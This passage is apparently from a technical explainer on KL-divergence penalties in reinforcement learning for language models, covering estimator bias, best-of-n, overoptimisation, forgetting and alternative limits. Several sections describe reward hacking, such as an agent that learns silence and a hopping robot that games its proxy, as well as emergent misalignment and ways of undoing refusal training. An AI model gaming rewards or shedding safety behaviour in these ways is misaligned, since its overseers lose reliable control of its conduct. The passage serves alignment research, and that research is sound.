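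K2 is biased, here by 28%, but the bias shrinks as the two policies get closer. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, Tang and Munos found K2 more accurate than K1 with few samples and less accurate with many, because averaging more samples reduces noise but not bias.

K3 can also be much noisier than K1. If a token's probability falls from 0.5 under the reference to 0.001 under the new policy, w is 500 and K3 is about 493 each time the new policy samples that token. A small batch usually won't contain that token and will underestimate the KL, while an occasional batch that does contain it will greatly overestimate the KL.

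### Good estimates with wrong gradients

Training also requires the gradient of the KL, which is how the KL changes when the model's parameters change. A change in the parameters alters the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy produces it. Many programs add an estimate of the KL to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiate it automatically. The resulting gradient includes only the change in the log-ratios, because the software treats the sampled tokens as fixed.

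Tang and Munos work out what each estimate then does on average:

- K1 has an average gradient of zero, because probabilities always sum to one. It adds noise and no penalty.
- K2 has the correct gradient for KL(new‖reference), although its value is biased.
- K3 has the gradient of KL(reference‖new), the divergence in the opposite direction.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results for the next token at a single position.

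GRPO popularized using K3 in the loss. Tang and Munos regard this use as a bug and show that its restraining effect is an accident. Multiplying the w − 1 term by any constant leaves the estimate unbiased but scales the strength of the penalty by that constant. If the constant is zero, K3 reduces to K1, which does not restrain the policy.

Close to the reference, penalizing either direction of KL has nearly the same effect on the policy. The two directions differ most for rare responses. In the earlier example, with a reward of 1 for a one-in-a-million response and β = 0.1, the best policy under the intended penalty on KL(new‖reference) gives that response 2.2% of the time. With a penalty on KL(reference‖new), the best policy gives it 90% of the time, since that divergence depends almost entirely on how much probability the other responses lose. The penalty wouldn't prevent a learner from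 reaching this policy, though the learner may never find it because it may never sample the response.

GRPO's penalty doesn't match this calculation exactly. It compares next-token distributions in contexts that the new policy produced, whereas KL(reference‖new) over whole responses requires contexts from the reference. Penalizing each token separately also ignores its effect on later tokens. In the full gradient, each token's term must include the log-ratios of all later tokens.

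Developers can get the full gradient by subtracting β times K1 from the reward and treating it as a fixed number. The reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes responses with a high log-ratio less likely, just as it does with responses that earn a low reward. Shah and colleagues compared four combinations of estimate and position:

| Estimate and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
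| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable for some values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | KL(reference‖new) at each token | Stable |

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on competition maths problems, always using fresh samples. Putting K1 in the reward gave higher scores than putting K3 in the loss on every test. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model's scores were a relative 6% higher on maths and 19% higher on university physics, chemistry and biology. The Llama model's scores were 16% higher on maths and 4% higher on science.

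The same β doesn't keep a model equally close to the reference under both methods, so part of this advantage may come from a difference in penalty strength. Tang and Munos instead compared rewards at equal KL, and found that K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave about the same reward when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths. The two methods differed greatly only when the policies began far apart, in an experiment where the 8-billion-parameter model learned to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. In that experiment, K3 barely reduced KL(new‖reference), the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily, and the full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster.

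K3 can fail in other settings too. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which trains models that don't write strictly from left to right, K3 caused sudden gradient spikes, while training with K2 was stable. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines K3's value with K2's gradient, so the software reports an unbiased KL and applies the intended penalty. But even K2's gradient is correct only for samples from the current policy. With samples from an outdated copy, all these penalties are biased unless the software reweights the samples, and the weights become very noisy over a long response.

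### The distance that best-of-n covers

Best-of-n changes a model's outputs without training by drawing n responses from the reference and keeping the one with the highest reward. Papers on alignment often compare it with reinforcement learning at equal KL from the reference, using the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL of best-of-n.

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the reference's responses that score below a given response. If rewards vary continuously, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. The TV is the probability that best-of-n adds in the region where its density exceeds 1, which comes to

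TV = n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)).

| n | KL (nats) | True TV | Pinsker's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.92 | vacuous |

At n = 16, the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality lowers the bound from 0.96 to 0.92, and the best possible bound for that KL is 0.84.

The KL is a much poorer guide to how often best-of-n produces rare behaviours. Best-of-16 can produce a behaviour only if at least one of its 16 draws contains it, so it can make the behaviour at most 16 times as likely. A one-in-a-million probability rises to at most 0.0016%. If we knew only that the KL was 1.84 nats, the two-outcome bound would allow it to rise to 16.5%.

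*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better response, and its KL approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16, and its value keeps growing with n.

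If no two responses earn the same reward, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference's most likely response. For n = 16 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long free-form answers but poor for multiple-choice questions. Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate for cases where the formula is poor, based on the reference's probability of the selected response.

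Ties also lower the KL. If a program marks answers right or wrong and the reference is right 10% of the time, a policy that draws 16 answers and returns a random correct one, if there is one, is right 81% of the time. Its KL from the reference is 1.42 nats, below the 1.84 nats that the formula gives. Mroueh uses the data-processing inequality to show that the formula remains an upper bound when responses can tie.

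### Reward gains and overoptimisation

If a reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference with parameter σ, a policy can raise its mean by at most √(2σ² KL), and best-of-n sampling comes close to this limit. For example, if rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 responses scores on average 1.77 above the reference mean, and the limit is 1.92.

The limit applies to the reward that the system optimises, usually the score of a model trained to predict human preferences. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied how this proxy reward differs from a "gold" reward that stands for what people actually want. As the policy moved away from the reference, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell. For best-of-n, they fitted the gain in gold reward with the curve d(a − bd), where d is √KL and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain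 peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL.

Later theory explains the rise better than the fall. Mroueh shows that the √KL shape follows from the tails of the reward distribution, so a better training algorithm can't avoid it, and that overestimation by the proxy lowers the gold gain. But overestimation alone doesn't produce a peak. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus an independent error, and that the gold reward and the error are both normally distributed. Tilting towards the proxy then raises the gold reward by a fixed share of the proxy's gain, however large the KL, and that share is half if the variances are equal. The gold reward falls only under some further condition, such as errors that are worst among the highest-scoring responses.

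Newer algorithms still have this problem, as DPPO's worsening AlpacaEval results showed. A KL budget can stop training before the peak, but the developer has to find the peak by testing, because the number of nats at which it occurs varies between reward models.

### Forgetting

Developers also hope a small KL will preserve what the model could already do. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor* by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use, and by training a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed answers, with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks.

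Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss of old ones. Supervised fine-tuning could match it on the new task only with much more forgetting. The best predictor of forgetting was KL(reference‖new), averaged over prompts from the new task. In the language models, a curve based on this KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

In an image-recognition network small enough to train to convergence many times, KL(reference‖new) explained 96% of the variation, KL(new‖reference) 93% and TV 80%. Measures of how much the network's weights had changed explained between 34% and 58%.

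With the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues could also test cause and effect. They calculated which set of fully correct labels was closest in KL to the original network's outputs, and used those labels for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. So forgetting depends on how far the training data lie from what the model would already produce, and supervised training isn't harmful in itself.

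Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it learns from the model's own responses. Among models that always answer correctly, the one with the smallest KL from the original keeps only the original's correct answers, in their original proportions. Its KL is log(1/s), where s is the original success rate. This minimum is 0.69 nats for a problem the original model solves half the time and 4.6 nats for one it solves 1% of the time. Learning from mistakes seems to matter less. A version of reinforcement learning that used only correct responses caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while a method that used fixed examples of both good and bad answers caused about as much as ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

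Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, found the same relationship between KL and forgetting across several models. In one comparison, supervised fine-tuning lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 84.1% to 53.2%. With GRPO instead, the score was 83.8%.

Shenfeld and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to justify the relationship between the KL on a new task and losses on other tasks. They bound the change in a benchmark score by √(2 KL), which is twice as large as necessary. But the bound requires the KL on the benchmark's own prompts, and their experiments measure it on prompts from the new task. A model could match the reference on every maths prompt and differ completely on history questions, so Pinsker's inequality can't explain why the KL on one task predicts losses on another. They acknowledge that the mechanism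 is unknown and that they haven't tested the relationship in the largest models.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions. Emergent misalignment is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, since the training data may look harmless or cover only one subject.

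Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned open models on four datasets of bad code or bad legal, medical or security advice, while penalizing KL divergence from the original model. They then asked the models general questions, checked whether the models had learned the narrow task, and ran separate tests with harmless training data.

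The KL penalty prevented emergent misalignment and kept the models' answers coherent. But it stopped them from learning the narrow task, and it performed poorly on a harmless arithmetic task that required answers unlike the original model's. The method that worked best overall mixed in ordinary training examples instead of using a KL penalty. It selected examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did.

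Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL on the fine-tuning data itself, so the penalty directly discouraged learning the narrow task, and the models may have stayed safe partly because they learned less. A penalty computed on general prompts would target the spread of misalignment more precisely, and Pinsker's inequality would then bound the change in the behaviour of interest. The protection may also be short-lived. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues in which a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread.

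### Why some recipes drop the penalty

Several open recipes for training reasoning models have left out the KL penalty since 2025. Qiying Yu and colleagues, who published one called DAPO that year, argue that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so a penalty on distance hinders training. Zichen Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, add that when a program checks the answers, there is no learned reward model to become unreliable as the policy moves away from the reference. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

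The experiments partly support them. Shah and colleagues found that smaller values of β gave higher scores on maths and on science tests outside the training data. Shenfeld and colleagues' models forgot little even without a penalty, because reinforcement learning on a model's own samples already favours nearby solutions.

One reply is that much of the experience with the penalty comes from GRPO's version, which puts K3 in the loss. That version doesn't apply the intended penalty and scored worse than K1 in the reward, so its poor results are weak evidence against a correct version. But a smaller β also helped with K1 in the reward, so a correct gradient doesn't settle whether the penalty is useful.

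The stronger reply concerns asynchronous training, in which some machines generate responses with outdated copies of the model while others update it. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on number puzzles, using three levels of delay. Runs without a penalty became unstable, but a penalty with a β of only 0.005 kept training stable, whether it was applied as K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths behaved the same way. These experiments show that a penalty can help, but not that it has to use a fixed reference. The masks proposed by Li and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues address outdated samples more directly, because they measure distance from the rollout policy, which generated those samples.

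Some developers compromise by replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model at regular intervals. According to Shah and colleagues, this can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. The KL then measures only the distance since the last replacement, so developers who want to measure the total drift have to keep the original model and compare against it.

Developers still commonly use a KL penalty to help keep the policy from exploiting a learned reward model. When a program checks the answers instead, open recipes often use a very small β or no penalty. The largest developers publish too little about their training to show which they prefer. A developer who drops the penalty can still estimate the KL from saved responses at any point in the run.

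## Harmful behaviour within a small KL budget

Two policies at the same KL from a reference can behave harmfully at very different rates. At 1.84 nats, best-of-16 can raise the probability of a harmful behaviour from 0.0001% to at most 0.0016%, while a policy that uses the whole budget to make that behaviour more likely can reach 16.5%.

Total variation distance (TV) ranks these policies in the opposite order. It is 0.78 for best-of-16, which replaces many ordinary responses with better ones, and 0.165 for the harmful policy, which leaves its other responses in their original proportions. To judge whether a policy is safe, a developer therefore has to know which changes in behaviour account for its KL divergence. In training, those changes depend largely on the reward, and rewards contain errors.

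### Reward errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true value of a response plus an error. They prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL and with no gain in true value. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. Their construction has three steps:

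1. Choose a threshold t far above ordinary rewards.
2. Raise the total probability of all responses with a reward above t to c/t, where c is the gain in average reward that the policy is aiming for. Keep these responses in their original proportions.
3. Scale down the probability of everything else to make room.

Each boosted response is worth more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The KL is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero as the threshold t rises.

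For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the reference, for any x above 1. With c = 10 and a threshold of 1,000, the policy raises the probability of an extreme reward from one in a billion to 1%. This adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of one million, the policy produces an extreme reward only once in 100,000 responses. The average reward still rises by about 15, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the probability of exceeding x were e^(−x) instead, raising the threshold would bring the KL divergence towards c nats rather than zero.

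The construction works for language models because any distribution over whole responses corresponds to some policy for choosing tokens. If the true value of responses is light-tailed, its average barely changes when KL is close to zero. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, which limits TV to at most 0.012 when the KL is 0.0003 nats. In the example, TV is only 0.00001. If the extreme rewards go to meaningless text, the training has achieved nothing and done little harm. The policy is dangerous only if one response in 100,000 can do enormous damage.

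The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the KL, in which case true value might also rise. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL cap, because a policy at the cap can still raise its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and they expect it to sacrifice quality to do so. They base this expectation on an informal model, not a proof.

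### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

They also searched for token strings with extreme scores. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from that model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. A policy with the same KL that produced only the best one in 630,000 of the model's ordinary responses would gain far more. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

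Light-tailed errors are not enough to make a KL budget safe. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the gold reward fall at high KL. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors in real reward models depend on true value. In one of their examples, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero except for responses within 1 of the average, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. A very high proxy score then almost always comes from a response in that range with a large error. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, average true value levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but the highest scores come mostly from responses near the top of the range.)

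*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which depends on the average of a power of the probability ratio and so penalises large ratios more heavily. For order 2, it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The policy with a threshold of 1,000 has a KL of only 0.15 nats but a χ² of about 100,000.

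Zhang and colleagues prove that any fixed Rényi budget of order above 1 limits the gain in average reward when tails fall roughly as e^(−x^θ), including the heavy-tailed cases where θ is below 1. Their limit is loose for small budgets, because it stays above twice the reward's scale even when the two policies are identical. For order 2, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a simpler limit that does shrink to zero:

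|E_P[r] − E_Q[r]| ≤ σ √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward r under the reference. This needs only a finite σ, so it covers the 1/x³ example, where σ is about 0.87 and a χ² of 0.1 limits the gain to 0.27.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small reward model and judged it with a larger one. They artificially made the reward tails heavy by raising the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps the ranking of responses. With a KL penalty, scores from the larger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they generally rose and levelled off. But every penalty had the same coefficient, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so the Rényi runs had the stronger penalty, which could account for part of the difference.

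In a second test, the heavy tails came from the reward model's own flaws. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to find token strings that a reward model scored highly without seeing the prompt. Under the KL penalty, target scores again rose while scores from a separate reward model fell. Rényi penalties kept the two scores from diverging. This is better evidence that the problem can arise without anyone altering the rewards. However, the plots show rewards for the trained policies, while the theory concerns tails under the reference.

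### A reference that only imitates trusted people

A KL budget can also fail because of the reference. Developers may want a model to stay close to the conduct of trusted people, but the reference is a model that has learned to predict what they do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that keeping a policy close to such a reference doesn't keep its behaviour close to that of the people it imitates.

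Suppose trusted people never take some action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of one in a thousand because the training data can't rule it out. If a policy is identical to this imitation, KL(policy‖imitation) is zero but KL(policy‖people) is infinite. Imitation training reduces KL(people‖imitation), which hardly penalises giving a small probability to an action people never take.

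Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act. Each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest program halves its initial weight. For any event that has never happened before, each hypothesis has a variant in which people act as the original predicts until the event, then follow a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the variant from the original.

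If the variant needs Δ more bits to describe, the imitator must give it at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. A policy that follows the plan after the event therefore has a KL from the imitator of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over the rest of its life. The Δ bits describe the event, the reward function, a search for the plan and a number that sets its target, so Δ doesn't depend on how many actions follow. If Δ were 1,000, the limit would be about 693 nats, or 0.0007 nats per action over a million actions.

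More training data helps very little. As the data covers more events, the simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The argument assumes an ideal imitator, which nobody can build and which a language model only loosely resembles. It also assumes that unprecedented events with short descriptions occur, that the agent is capable of finding the plan, and that earning nearly the maximum reward is harmful. The theorem gives no estimate of Δ, so it can't show that any particular budget is unsafe. In practice, it gives a reason to expect that a learned reference will assign simple but inhuman behaviour a higher probability than the humans it learned from would.

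Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and an empty reply scored 0.5. Instead of penalizing KL, they built the policy so that its total KL from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

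With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student also said nothing. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty lines. After that, the reference policy was likely to continue the silence, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated Mixtral's original teacher above the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

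Longer conversations did not weaken the change in behaviour, even though they lowered the KL per token. At 20 nats, both the total amount of silence and its frequency increased in longer conversations. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total KL rather than the KL per token.

These budgets are large under the two-outcome bound. With 20 nats, a policy can always do something that its reference does once in 485 million conversations, and 10 nats is enough for something the reference does once in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps saying nothing in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, Mixtral overestimates how often people do this, but they didn't measure the real frequency. The experiment also didn't test their claim that reward-maximising plans are simple, because silence is simple whether or not it earns the most reward.

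Cohen and colleagues propose a "pessimistic" imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns it. If the truth is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people it imitates do. Any KL budget measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same budget measured from the people. The probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the agent uses the remainder as the probability of asking a human for help. These requests become rare over time. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

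### Large changes in a few tokens

Safety training shows how much a model's behaviour can change within a few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base models by measuring the KL at each position of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The KL was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

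The safety-trained models nearly always began with a stock refusal. Llama's chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests. Such an opening made even the base models mostly safe. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

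The KL from such a change looks tiny when averaged over tokens. If a base model opens with a refusal 5% of the time, making refusal certain adds 3.0 nats of KL. Spread over 325 tokens, the length of one Llama refusal in the paper, that is 0.009 nats per token. Undoing safety training can require a similarly small KL. If a model refuses 99% of the time, a policy that never refuses can be 4.6 nats away, or 0.014 nats per token over a response of the same length. Judging the change by this average is a mistake, because a bound based on the KL of the whole response would use the full 3.0 or 4.6 nats.

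Qi and colleagues attribute the concentration to the training data. People rarely write examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and once a model has learned to refuse at the start, it rarely produces such an answer during reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues made the changes extend further into the answer by training on examples of this kind.

Later papers add an explanation based on weak gradients at late token positions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that these gradients are small whatever the training objective, because a base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger gradients partly because they influence every later prediction.

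Several methods now try to spread the change across more of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and reports about three times as much total suppression of unsafe tokens as standard preference training. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety and finds that its KL from the base model is high throughout responses to safety prompts but low on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the change concentrated but moves it. The model first assesses the request, then produces a decision token that controls the rest of the response, and the KL peaks around that token.

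In all this work, a larger KL from the base model on harmful requests indicates success. A policy with zero KL from the Llama base model would still answer 68.6% of the harmful requests, so a KL budget protects against harmful behaviour only when the reference is safe.

### Limiting the largest probability ratio

A developer can also limit probability ratios directly, as best-of-n does by construction. If no response's ratio exceeds M, then no behaviour can become more than M times as likely, and the average of any non-negative harm score can grow by at most a factor of M, even if the score has no upper limit. The KL can't exceed the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is called the max-divergence.

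The policy that earns the most reward under this limit keeps only the top 1/M of the reference's actions and chooses among them as the reference would. Jessica Taylor named this policy a quantilizer, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times the reference's, and no other strategy with the same cost guarantee earns more reward.

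The table compares limits on four measures, each set to the value that best-of-16 reaches. The χ² value comes from Mroueh's formula, (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If a behaviour has reference probability q, a χ² limit allows it a probability of at most q + √(χ² q(1 − q)), which follows from grouping outcomes by whether they show the behaviour. The reward column assumes normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, for which best-of-16 itself gains 1.77.

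| Limit | Largest possible gain in average reward | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| TV of 0.78 | Unlimited | 78% |
| KL(new‖reference) of 1.84 nats | 1.92 | 16.5% |
| χ² of 7.26 | 1.78 | 0.27% |
| Largest ratio of 16 | 1.97 | 0.0016% |

TV is the worst limit here. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy with a TV budget raises the probability only of actions that maximise the proxy reward, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. The ratio limit gives by far the best protection, and with these rewards it achieves no less gain than the KL limit. However, the quantilizer uses 2.77 nats. To stay within 1.84 nats, it would have to keep the top 16% of responses, and its gain would fall to 1.52, about a fifth below that of the best policy with that KL.

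A ratio limit restricts improvement much more when good behaviour is rare. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a ratio limit of 16 caps its success rate at 16%, while a policy with a KL budget of 1.84 nats could reach 55%. Any limit on distance restricts a rare correct proof as much as an equally rare harmful act.

Probability ratios also multiply over successive decisions. Ten independent choices, each from the top 10% of actions, can make a sequence ten billion times as likely as under the reference policy. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to decisions over time and gives an efficient algorithm for problems with finitely many states.

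Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee for cases where the proxy may greatly overestimate a policy's performance but can underestimate it only by a limited amount. If instead only the underestimates can be large, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has a better guarantee than quantilization.

Carey tested quantilizers on a car stuck between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a misleading reward. The hopping robot earned its proxy reward by leaning forward. Quantilizers achieved more true reward than full optimisation in all three tasks, but clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task. In pinball, the one task where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on samples of human play, so they only approximated the policies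 in the theorem.

### Chi-squared penalties

A χ² limit is stricter than a KL limit but looser than a ratio limit, because it penalises large ratios heavily without forbidding them. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak to stop a model from overfitting to a fixed set of preference data. Their one-line change to direct preference optimisation adds an implicit χ² penalty. Their guarantee requires the data to cover the responses of only one good policy, rather than those of every candidate policy.

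*Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies χ² to state distributions and proves that this can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The earlier inequality for σ√χ² shows how. Suppose the proxy and the true reward, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.8 under the reference. The proxy is then 0.8 times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with a standard deviation of 0.6. If χ² is 1, the remainder's average can rise by at most 0.6. A policy that raises the proxy by 0.9 must therefore raise the true reward by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375.

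This argument doesn't require independent errors, and it allows heavy tails as long as the variance is finite. But a developer has to know the correlation, and a sample with none of the extreme errors will make it look too high.

State distributions matter because a small change in actions can lead a policy to very different states, as with the robot that turned at two junctions. In several environments designed to encourage reward hacking, *Correlated Proxies* found that limiting the change in states led to more true reward than limiting the change in actions. Penalties based on χ² were also less sensitive to their coefficient than KL penalties, and often did better. The method trains a separate network to estimate how much the state distributions differ, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

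Samples can miss the responses that contribute most to χ² or have the largest ratio. If a policy raises a one-in-a-million behaviour to one in a thousand, its χ² is about 1, but 100 responses sampled from the policy have a 90% chance of containing no example. The estimated χ² would then be close to zero. A developer who keeps the reference model can compute each response's probability under both models and check the ratio before releasing it. If the developer withholds every response with a ratio above M and draws again, the largest ratio is at most M divided by the share of responses that pass.
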